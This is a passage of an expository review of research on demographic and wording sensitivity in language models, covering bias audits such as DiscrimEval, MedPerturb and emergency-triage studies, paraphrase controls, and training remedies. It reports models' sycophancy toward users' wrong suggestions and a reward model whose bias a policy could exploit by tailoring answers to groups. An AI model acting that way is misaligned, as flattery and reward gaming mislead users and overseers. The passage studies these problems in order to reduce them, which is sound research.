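Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on a set of such decisions, now known as DiscrimEval. A language model proposed 96 topics and wrote a template for each, with gaps for a person's age, race and gender. The researchers kept 70 templates, which cover decisions about loans, work visas, organ transplants and a figure-skating competition, among others. In each one, "yes" is the answer the person would want. Filling the gaps with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups gave 9,450 prompts. A second version used first and last names to suggest race and gender instead of stating them.

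The researchers measured the log-odds of a favourable decision:

L = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

The discrimination score of a group is its average L minus that of a reference group, with the other attributes held equal. The reference person is a white man aged 60. A score of +1 corresponds to a rise from a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Log-odds are more useful here than probabilities, because a probability that is already 95% has little room to rise.

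Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the reference, and disfavoured people over 60. When names replaced explicit labels, the effects of race and gender were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also rewrote the prompts in six ways, for example as a list of pros and cons, in emotional language, or with typing errors. Emotional language made the effects larger and a formal list made them smaller, but their direction stayed the same.

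Adding a sentence to the prompt removed most of the effect. The average score fell to about 0.15 with either a statement that using protected characteristics was illegal or an instruction to imagine a profile without them. The new decisions still correlated at about 92% with the old ones, so the model had not begun to give everyone the same answer.

The results for age are harder to judge than those for race, because the expected benefit of an organ transplant depends on the patient's age, and a 100-year-old applicant for a junior accounting job is unusual enough to make most people hesitate.

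### Patients who sound unsure

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, applied the same method to medical advice and added changes in how patients write. They filtered out sex-specific conditions and took 100 texts, half about cancer patients and half from a Reddit forum for health questions. The model Llama-3-8B then edited each text in four ways. It swapped the patient's sex, removed all signs of it, added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", or added exclamations and words such as "really".

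Four models answered three yes/no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or a similar resource. Thirty-six medical students answered the same questions. Three of them read each text, and none saw two versions of the same case.

To measure stability, Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information. If a is the answer before the edit and b the answer after it, then

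MI = Σ P(a, b) log₂ ( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

where the sum runs over the four combinations of "yes" and "no". The value is zero if the first answer gives no information about the second. It was higher for the students than for the models in nearly every comparison, so Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that sex and style influence models more than they influence human experts.

The measure does not support this conclusion well, because mutual information is always low when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a model recommends a test for 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer, while the students recommend a test for half the patients and change a fifth of their answers, equally in both directions. The mutual information is 0.08 for the model and 0.28 for the students, even though only the students changed any answers.

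The models' answers were uneven. They almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource, while the students suggested managing at home about 37 percentage points more often. The students would probably have scored higher even if both groups had been equally consistent.

The students did respond to a different kind of edit. For another 100 cases, GPT-4 turned the description into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, then summarised the patient's side. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often. The models' averages hardly changed. The summaries probably left out something important or made the symptoms sound milder. Different students read the two versions, so some changes on individual cases must reflect disagreement between people, but that alone would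 not shift the average so far in one direction.

### A control for the wording

Yang and colleagues object to any audit that compares an original text only with its edited version. They swapped the patient's sex in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When the researchers kept the patient's sex the same and had one sentence of each question reworded, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference of about seven questions could easily be chance.

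An edit that changes incidental wording along with the factor being tested is a compound treatment, a term borrowed from epidemiology. A tester can change a patient's sex by replacing "he" with "she", writing "28F", adding a woman's name, or stating the patient's sex in a separate sentence. If these versions affect the model differently, there is no single "effect of sex" to measure.

Epidemiologists deal with this in three ways. They can define the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over versions is still informative. Yang and colleagues chose the third and used harmless paraphrases as the control, much like a placebo. Tamkin and colleagues had already done something close to the second. They rewrote the text around the demographic words in six ways and also varied the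 demographic words themselves by using names. Most effects kept their direction throughout, but the effect for Black people was clear only with the explicit label, not with names, so the word "Black" may have caused much of it.

A fair control must change the text about as much as the edit under study does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on the question about managing at home rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore had GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times to write a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens as the targeted edit, to within half a percentage point. In one 58-token message, swapping the patient's sex changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". As a simpler control, they put an irrelevant sentence before the original message, such as "A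 family member came with me to the appointment."

The main test compares the two edits text by text. Let sᵢ be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers to text i before and after the swap, and let bᵢ be the divergence before and after the paraphrase. Then

Δᵢ = sᵢ − bᵢ

t = (average of Δᵢ) / (standard deviation of Δᵢ / √n)

A large positive t means the swap changes the answers more than the paraphrase does. Pairing the two divergences helps because a model that is nearly undecided about a case will respond strongly to any edit, and subtracting one divergence from the other removes part of that variation. Flip rates and mutual information give only one number per dataset, so for these the researchers resampled the texts 1,000 times to see how much the difference varied.

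They also checked the method on two questions with obvious answers. After swapping the patient's sex, they asked "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for the 70-billion-parameter version, far more often than after a paraphrase. They then asked the same question after making the patient one year older. This had no clear effect beyond the control, although one of the five measures was narrowly significant at the 5% level for the smaller model. The method therefore detected a very large effect and mostly ignored a trivial one, but audits usually look for effects between these two sizes.

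### The audits repeated with a control

Yang and colleagues then applied their control to several published datasets. The last column of the table shows whether the test used the direction of a change or only its size.

| Dataset | Models | Result compared with matched paraphrases | Test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | No clear effect of sex in the smaller, a slight one in the larger | Size |
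| MedPerturb | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 5 of 120 tests significant, none for sex | Size |
| DiscrimEval | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0 of 14 contrasts significant | Size |
| Q-Pain | GPT-2 Large, Qwen3-8B and 32B | No sign that non-white patients got less treatment | Direction |
| Bias-in-Bios | Qwen3-8B and 32B | Shift of about −0.5 log-odds | Both |

On MedQA, the larger model changed its answer on 7.4% of questions after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a difference of about 13 questions. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level but would not be after adjusting for the four tests in the experiment.

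The 120 tests on MedPerturb cover four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. All five significant results came from the edit that added exclamations to the smaller model's inputs. On the question about managing at home, this edit changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did. Swapping or removing the patient's sex had no significant effect on any measure.

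Yang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times to measure random variation. The effect of the edit exceeded that variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. These 14 included swapping the patient's sex on two of the three questions for the larger model. Only two of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase control. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to two.

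The re-analysis does not refute all of the original MedPerturb study. It omitted two of the four original models, GPT-4 and Palmyra-Med, and nobody showed the paraphrases to medical students. If a paraphrase changed the models' answers but not the students', the models would still be more brittle than the students, though not because of the patient's sex.

For DiscrimEval, Yang and colleagues compared the reference person with 14 others, who each differed in one attribute. The raw effects on the 70B model were large and followed a similar pattern to those for Claude 2.0. They reached +1.00 log-odds for Black people and +0.70 for non-binary people, and fell to −0.72 for people aged 100. None was significantly larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase. The researchers do not claim to contradict the original result, which concerned a different model.

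Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, gave a clear positive result. Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, 4,472 biographies in the main sample, and asked the models to name each person's profession. They then fitted the equation

yᵢ(swapped) − yᵢ(paraphrased) = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where y is the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", ε is an error term, and d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. A negative β means that models are less inclined to answer "professor" when the person is a woman. The estimate was about −0.5 for both models, with a probability of arising by chance far below 10⁻²⁰.

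This shift of 0.5 in log-odds would lower a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%. But the models' probabilities were rarely close to 50%. Their log-odds typically differed by 15 to 20 between biographies, so the shift changed almost no answers. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher after the swap than after the paraphrase.

Some of these shifts are valid inferences. Suppose half of all professors and 90% of all nurses are women. Someone who knew only a person's gender would be right to put the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" 2.2 lower for a woman than for a man. A recruiter would still not want a model to apply that inference to someone whose biography states her work.

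### Small samples and altered meanings

A null result against the paraphrase control does not prove that an attribute has no effect. On MedQA, the published test for the smaller model implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 percentage points for the extra flips caused by the swap. The data are therefore compatible with both no effect and 30 extra changed diagnoses per thousand patients.

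The MedPerturb experiment used only 100 texts. If the swap and the paraphrase each flipped 10% of answers independently, the swap would need to add about 11 percentage points to its flip rate to pass Yang and colleagues' threshold, which corrects for multiple tests. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than counting flips, but each DiscrimEval contrast is still based on 70 scenarios. Confidence intervals would be more useful than counts of significant tests, because a reader could check whether they exclude an effect large enough to matter.

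The paraphrases may also change the meaning. Changing the description of the pain in the patient's arms from "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense" might make it sound slightly more serious to a doctor. A paraphraser allowed to change only one word cannot always avoid words with medical significance.

Longer paraphrases can change the meaning more. The version of the same message with added exclamations had so many changes that GPT-5.2 wrote a whole paragraph to match it. This paraphrase adds a statement that the pain is not a sharp stab and a question about whether the problem is urgent. A model might be right to change its answer in response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that changes of meaning inflate the control, which makes a real effect of the targeted edit harder to detect.

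In the MedPerturb experiment, the control paraphrases were better matched to the edits of the patient's sex than to the edits of style. When the edit swapped or removed the patient's sex, 98% of the paraphrases changed the intended share of tokens. Only 22% of the edits that changed over a fifth of the tokens had a matching paraphrase, and the other paraphrases all changed too few tokens. Nearly all of these larger edits were style edits. The null results for sex are therefore more convincing than those for style, though the experiment used only 100 texts.

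### Changes that cancel and changes that add up

A test that uses only the size of a change can miss a consistent bias. For example, a model might start with a 50% chance of answering "yes" on each of 70 decisions. Describing the person as Black raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 every time, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the cases and lowers them by 1 in the other half. Both edits produce changes of the same size, so every Δᵢ is zero and the test detects no difference. Yet the average chance of "yes" is 73% with the first edit and 50% with the second.

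The real scenarios were less tidy, but the average effect for Black people on the 70B model was +1.00. Yang and colleagues explain that their signed regression applies less directly to a comparison with a single reference person than to a swap that can go both ways. But they recorded the log-odds for the reference, the edited version and the paraphrase, so they could have subtracted the paraphrase's value from the edited version's in each scenario and tested whether the average differed from zero. Without that test, the result of 0 out of 14 does not show whether the Llama models favour anyone. MedPerturb records each patient's original sex, so a signed test is possible there too.

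For small shifts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with the square of the change in log-odds, so a small constant shift is hard to detect among larger random ones. Suppose both edits cause random shifts with a standard deviation of 1, and the swap also adds 0.3 in one direction. A signed test would need about 140 texts for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, while a test on squared shifts would need about 3,300. Yang and colleagues compared the power of their measures in simulations, but they modelled the effect of an edit as random shifts centred on zero. Their simulations therefore test how well each measure detects erratic responses and don't cover a constant bias.

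However, the effects of paraphrases do not always cancel. Q-Pain consists of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, and its creators found that GPT-2 Large denied treatment to some groups more often, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the study with signed tests. After correction for the number of tests, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, as were 18 of 28 comparisons between a text and its paraphrase. The paraphrases must have moved the model's answers in a consistent direction, perhaps because GPT-2 is sensitive to features of GPT-5.2's style. An audit of bias therefore needs both a signed test and a control for rewording.

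The test should also check for bias in either direction. In a second Q-Pain experiment, Yang and colleagues tested only whether non-white patients got less treatment. For Black and white patients on GPT-2 Large, the estimate was +0.117, with a p-value of 0.999. They count this as a null result, but a shift this large in favour of Black patients would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. When the control was an added sentence instead of paraphrases, the shift was much smaller and no longer clear, so the paraphrases may have caused it. Still, a one-sided test would miss the kind of favouritism that Tamkin and colleagues found in Claude 2.0.

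### Emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, recorded the direction of every change in the models' ratings. They used records of emergency visits to a Boston hospital and asked five models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least). Each text gave the patient's age, complaint, vital signs and medication, plus an invented first name. The texts formed 9,346 pairs, in which "Keisha, 59-year-old female" in one version might become "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" in the other.

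They report the share of pairs with different ratings and a ratio, the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating divided by the number in which the man did. They also tried several changes to the prompt, including one that removed the name, age and sex:

| Model | Sex and name swapped: changed | Ratio | Name, age and sex removed: changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
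| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to a person's sex beyond random variation. They set a threshold of 5% in advance. When they ran 499 texts through Gemini-3-Flash twice, only two ratings changed, but they did not repeat this check on the other models.

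The condition with details removed can serve as that check, although Young and Matthews treat it as a remedy for bias. Once the name, age, sex and pronouns are gone, the two texts in a pair should be identical, so any difference in rating is noise. Nemotron, DeepSeek and Mistral changed their ratings about as often, or more often, on these identical texts as on texts with swapped attributes. The comparison is imperfect because removing the age might make a case harder to rate and the answers less stable. Still, the flip rates support the claim of sensitivity well for only two of the five models, Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano.

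DeepSeek's results show that a test of how often ratings change can miss an effect on the direction of the changes. Its flip rate was 12.0% with the swap and 11.9% with the details removed, when the two texts were identical, so a comparison of flip rates would find no effect of sex. But with the swap, the woman got the less urgent rating in about 765 pairs and the man in about 356, a net disadvantage for women in 4.4% of all pairs. With the details removed, the two numbers were almost equal.

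Repeating identical texts controls for randomness but not for the effect of wording, as Yang and colleagues objected. Young and Matthews came close to answering this objection with another control, in which they replaced the name with one from the same sex and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its ratings, with a ratio of 1.02. When they changed only the words for sex, it changed 11.0%, with a ratio of 1.57. An irrelevant edit of similar size caused nearly as many changes, but only the edit to the patient's sex pushed the ratings in one direction. The paper gives no formula for the ratio when both versions have the same sex, which makes the control harder to interpret. The control also doesn't cover rewording of the symptoms.

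The same control does not work for Gemini. Replacing only the name changed 18.5% of its ratings and replacing only the sex changed 19.2%, although replacing both had changed just 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and sex reinforce each other and make the model's ratings more stable. A simpler explanation is that differences between online services caused many of these changes. They ran the name-only and sex-only conditions through a different service from the main experiment, apparently without rerunning the original texts there, so the services' differences could account for much of both figures.

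They also infer that age carries part of DeepSeek's bias, because the ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and sex but kept the age. But age is the same in both versions of a pair, so it cannot by itself favour one of them. In this condition they compared the stripped text with the original, which still stated the patient's sex, and that difference may explain the remaining imbalance.

Changes to the prompt often made the ratings less stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rate to between 46.9% and 63.9% in four models. An instruction to ignore demographics raised it from 12.7% to 34.3% in Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% in GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews suggest that such instructions draw attention to the patient's sex. Without repeated runs of the same prompts, the increase could also be noise. The ratio stayed close to 1 in Mistral, which is consistent with noise,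 but fell to 0.80 in GPT-4.1-Nano, where the instruction seems to have introduced a bias against men.

A calibration check, which tests whether a rating means the same for women and men, would not have revealed the bias in DeepSeek. Among patients whom DeepSeek gave the same rating, women and men had entered hospital at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Calibration compares groups, so it does not test whether a female patient would have received the same rating had she been a man.

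The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. A patient's sex may be relevant here, since heart attacks are more common in men at most ages, but doctors have also tended to investigate and treat them less thoroughly in women. The model may have learned the difference in risk, the difference in care, or both. Young and Matthews do not claim that either version's rating is correct. Finding out would require comparing outcomes for women and men who arrived with the same recorded symptoms.

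## Training experiments

Audits can show that a finished model responds to a patient's sex or a spelling mistake, but not how it came to do so. Training experiments give some evidence about the cause. If researchers change one part of the training and the model becomes more or less brittle, that part probably contributes to the brittleness.

### Counterfactually augmented data

An early idea was to add counterfactual pairs to the training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had crowd workers edit film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did badly on the other set. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

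This can work because the edits balance how often a word appears with each label. Suppose "horror" appears in 10 positive and 60 negative reviews. If editors reverse the sentiment of every review but keep the genre, the word will appear in 70 positive and 70 negative reviews in the combined set of originals and edits. The word alone then gives no information about the label, so a classifier trained on the combined set is less likely to rely on it.

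Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained models on an augmented version of the sentence-pair dataset SNLI. These models generalised no better than models trained on a similar number of ordinary examples, and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples.

Joshi and He (2022) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Augmentation makes "horror" uninformative by balancing how often it appears in positive and negative reviews, and it does the same to any useful evidence that the editors leave unchanged. For example, "I watched it twice" is a good sign that the writer liked the film, and it might appear in 60 positive and 10 negative reviews. If editors reverse these reviews by changing only the adjectives, the augmented data will contain the phrase in 70 of each. Joshi and He also showed that augmentation can strengthen a spurious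 correlation, which could happen if editors often reversed a meaning by adding "not". On two crowdsourced datasets, they found that a lack of variety in the edits limited how well the models generalised.

Language models can now write such edits cheaply, but they too can overuse certain kinds of edit, and Raghavan and colleagues found that even strong models often change the wrong things. How developers use the edits also matters. Wu and colleagues' reward models improved more when training penalized differences in score between an input and its paraphrase than when the paraphrases were added as training examples.

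### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt with a misleading cue the same way it answers the prompt without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The clean prompts were multiple-choice questions, and in the altered versions the user mentioned liking one of the wrong answers.

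Chua and colleagues introduced the output-level version earlier. The model first answers the clean prompts, and the researchers then fine-tune the same model to give those answers to the altered prompts. People don't have to supply correct answers.

The activation-level version instead trains the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. If h(p) is the list at a given layer and position for prompt p, the penalty is

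average over layers and positions of ‖ h_new(altered prompt) − h_old(clean prompt) ‖²

where "old" refers to the model before training. The penalty covers only the last part of the prompt, where the two versions have the same words, because training on all positions made the model unstable.

To see whether this could work, Irpan and colleagues first overwrote the model's activations on the altered prompt with those from the clean one at every layer, without any training. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% before. This is about as high as the score can go, because the model gets 39% of the clean questions wrong. If the user's suggestion is a random one of the three wrong options, it will match a third of those errors by chance, so a model that ignored it would score 87%. Overwriting every layer is almost the same as giving the model the clean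 prompt, so the result for a single layer is more informative. Overwriting one layer raised the score to only 65%, which suggests that the cue acts through many layers.

The results after training were as follows. Accuracy is on the unaltered questions of MMLU, the set of exam questions mentioned earlier.

| Model | Avoids the wrong suggestion: before | Output-level | Activation-level | Accuracy: before | Output-level | Activation-level |
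|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Output-level training closed between 30% and 45% of the gap to a model unaffected by the suggestion, by the calculation used for Gemma 2 2B. Activation-level training did about as well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, its gain was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

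The results also depended on which model wrote the target answers. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before. Using the model's own answers avoids teaching it a weaker model's mistakes.

During output-level training of Gemma 3 4B, the activations for the clean and altered prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to two prompts while processing them more differently than before. Activation-level training brought the activations closer together but hardly raised the probability of the target answers.

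Consistency training reinforces whatever the model does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. The sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to avoid whatever the user favoured would also score well. Testing it with correct suggestions would distinguish this habit from invariance. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

### Training on many formats

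The obvious way to make a model less sensitive to layout is to train it on many layouts. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared this with other remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the spread in accuracy over ten formats, and tested whether each remedy lowered it compared with a prompt that contained two solved examples:

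| Remedy | How it works | Models with a significantly lower spread |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Subtracts the model's average leaning towards each answer | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | Averages the probabilities over several formats | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains a small set of added weights | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy the most, but it left the spread about the same on six models and widened it on one. Adding a penalty for differences between formats lowered accuracy and widened the spread. When the researchers fine-tuned on an unrelated dataset, accuracy fell below that of the two-example prompt. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models the tasks without making them much less sensitive to format.

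They also tested two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. The average spreads were 3.2 and 4.5 points, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, although they reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points. Voting doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the model has to run once per format for each answer.

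In all eight smaller models, accuracy varied more between formats when the model wrote its answer than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. Hua and colleagues found the opposite, but the two results may be compatible, because Seleznyov and colleagues scored written answers by exact match instead of using a judge.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, studied larger changes, including paraphrases. They trained four models on 48 datasets, each with several prompt templates, and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not seen in training. Their simplest successful method used one template in each batch (the group of examples used for one update of the model). Compared with training on a single template per dataset, this method raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B.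 But several of the multi-template methods lowered the score on the worst template for Llama3.1-8B.

Even with the best methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. Some of this gap may come from the score, which measures how closely the wording of the model's answer matches that of the expected one.

Two more elaborate methods generally did no better than varying the templates. One adds a Jensen-Shannon penalty on differences between the outputs for two templates, and the other trains the model's internal representations to group prompts with the same meaning. Both had their intended effects during training. But on new tasks, the Llama models trained with the first method lost their advantage in consistency, and Llama3.2-1B was less consistent with it than with any other multi-template method. The models seem to have learned that particular templates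 were equivalent without learning a general rule about wording.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also found that putting all the templates for an example in one batch worked less well, and they attribute this to conflicting updates. For 57% to 64% of the model's parameters, some templates' updates raised the value while others lowered it. With five templates, random signs would produce such a conflict for 94% of parameters. The updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so they tended to point in similar directions.

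### Correcting systematic shifts

Batch Calibration adjusts a model's answers without training it, by subtracting each answer's average log-probability over a batch of texts. Its success suggests that a change of format often pushes many answers in the same direction. Suppose a new layout makes a model favour "yes", so that the average log-probability is −0.3 for "yes" and −1.5 for "no". On one text, the model gives −0.5 to "yes" and −0.93 to "no", so it answers "yes". Subtracting the averages leaves −0.2 for "yes" and 0.57 for "no", which changes the answer to "no" because the model favoured "yes" less on this text than on average.

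This correction does harm if most of the right answers are "yes", because the model's leaning towards "yes" is then justified. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the examples, Batch Calibration's performance fell the most relative to the other methods.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, look for similar shifts in the outputs of modules, the parts that make up a network. If M(x) is a module's output for input x and δ is a random perturbation, the shift is

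E_δ M(x + δ) − M(x)

The shift can differ from zero even if the perturbations average to zero. For example, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero outputs 0 when its input is 0. If noise changes that input to +1 half the time and −1 the other half, the unit outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5.

The remedy is to estimate the shift and subtract it:

M*(x) = M(x) − b(x)

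The term b is a constant in the simplest version and a linear function of the module's input in the more flexible one. Zhou and colleagues fit this function by regression on clean prompts and their perturbed versions. The regression needs no labels and has an exact solution, so the large model does not need retraining.

Whether debiasing helps depends on the directions of the shifts. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of zero correctly scores one text −2 and another +2. If typing errors add 3 to both scores, the first text gets the wrong label, and subtracting 3 corrects it. If the errors instead move the scores to −0.2 and +0.2, both labels are still right but easier to overturn, and subtracting a constant would move one score away from the threshold and the other closer to it. If the errors move the scores further apart, no correction is needed. Zhou and colleagues found that debiasing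 helped in some cases but not in others, and that the perturbations sometimes improved performance.

They tested the linear version on nine tasks and three models. One set of perturbations changed the format, and the other added typing errors, markup and unusual characters. All figures except the share recovered are percentages of accuracy, averaged over tasks:

| Perturbation | Model | Lost to perturbation | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
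|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen-3-8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

For Llama with text perturbations, the correction gained roughly 14% of clean accuracy on perturbed prompts but lost 16% on clean prompts. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about half of the prompts were perturbed. For Llama with format changes, the share recovered varied so much between tasks that the correction must have lowered accuracy on some of them.

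The researchers chose tasks on which the models did well with clean prompts and lost over 1% of their performance to perturbations, so the losses are larger than on typical tasks. In most of the experiments, the first word of the output determined the answer. In preliminary tests on longer answers, correcting early layers recovered much of the loss, but correcting layer 32 made the results worse. The method requires access to the model's weights.

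Correcting an average shift offers little protection against someone who searches for the most harmful edit. Adversarial training addresses this by searching at each step for a change that raises the loss, then training the model to answer correctly despite it. Li and colleagues explain that many methods alter the numbers that represent words, because words themselves cannot change by small amounts. The search requires extra computation, and the training examples need known correct answers. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of change it covers, as does the training against synonym swaps that Zhang and colleagues examined.

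### Why ordinary reinforcement learning does not give invariance

A change of format should never matter to most tasks, but a person's race or sex matters to some. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to train a model to ignore these attributes only where they are irrelevant. They used a language model, Kimi K2.5, to write 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled them according to a policy developed with experts:

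| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the attribute | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

They started from a single base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and first fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that did not refer to people. Then they applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the responses with higher scores more likely. GRPO standardises the scores within each prompt:

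zᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Standardising the scores for each prompt separately removes any difference in average score between the two prompts in a pair from GRPO's training signal. Suppose three responses to the woman's prompt score 2, 4 and 6, and three responses to the man's score 5, 7 and 9. After standardisation, both groups become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the 3-point gap between them is lost.

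Standardising rewards within each group removes one harmless kind of bias. If a reward model adds the same amount to every response to a man, the addition cancels. But if it scores a warm tone higher for women and a plain list higher for men, the ranking within each group changes, and GRPO will train the language model to write differently for men and women.

Demir and colleagues found signs of both kinds of bias in Skywork, the reward model they used. When they gave it the same response under both prompts of a pair, it scored the response higher under the white person's prompt in 69.0% of cases and under the man's in 73.8%, by about 0.24 points on average. Most of this difference was constant and would cancel. But responses also scored slightly higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for sex. A model can therefore raise its score by tailoring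 its answers to the group.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

The researchers tried four objectives that link the two prompts. Let x and x′ be the prompts, y and y′ the responses to them, and r the reward. Let τ be a program that swaps words such as "she" and "he" in a response and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Response Matching* adds a penalty on differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts:

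loss = GRPO loss + λ × average JSD over tokens

This also penalises harmless differences, such as a pronoun that ought to change.

*Reward Symmetrization* scores each response under both prompts and averages the results:

reward = ½ [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

A response that does well for only one group scores lower than one that does equally well for both. But the score is an average, which doesn't reflect the gap between the two groups' scores, so a response with scores of 10 and 2 still ranks above one with 5 and 5.

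*Reward Expectation Matching* penalises the gap between the average rewards μ and μ′ of the two groups of responses:

penalty = ½ (μ − μ′)²

*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* makes the comparison under one prompt at a time:

penalty = ½ [ E r(x, y) − E r(x, τ(y′)) ]² + ½ [ E r(x′, y′) − E r(x′, τ(y)) ]²

The last change is necessary because a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common scale. Its training compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding 3 points to every response under one prompt would not affect that training at all. Suppose the reward model does add 3 points under the man's prompt, and that the answers written for the woman are really 3 points better:

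| | Scored under the woman's prompt | Scored under the man's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written for the woman | 8 | 11 |
| Answers written for the man | 5 | 8 |

Reward Expectation Matching compares the woman's answers under her prompt (8) with the man's under his (8) and finds no gap, but comparing the answers within either column shows the true difference of 3 points. If the two sets of answers were equally good, the untransformed method would instead find a gap of 3 and train the model to create a real difference.

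Equal average rewards do not guarantee similar answers. Both gaps would be zero if women got reassurance and men got technical detail, provided the reward model scored the two equally under either prompt. The program τ is also simple. It leaves names and hints about a person's background unchanged, and it swaps words that refer to other people in the text.

### Slower growth in demographic differences

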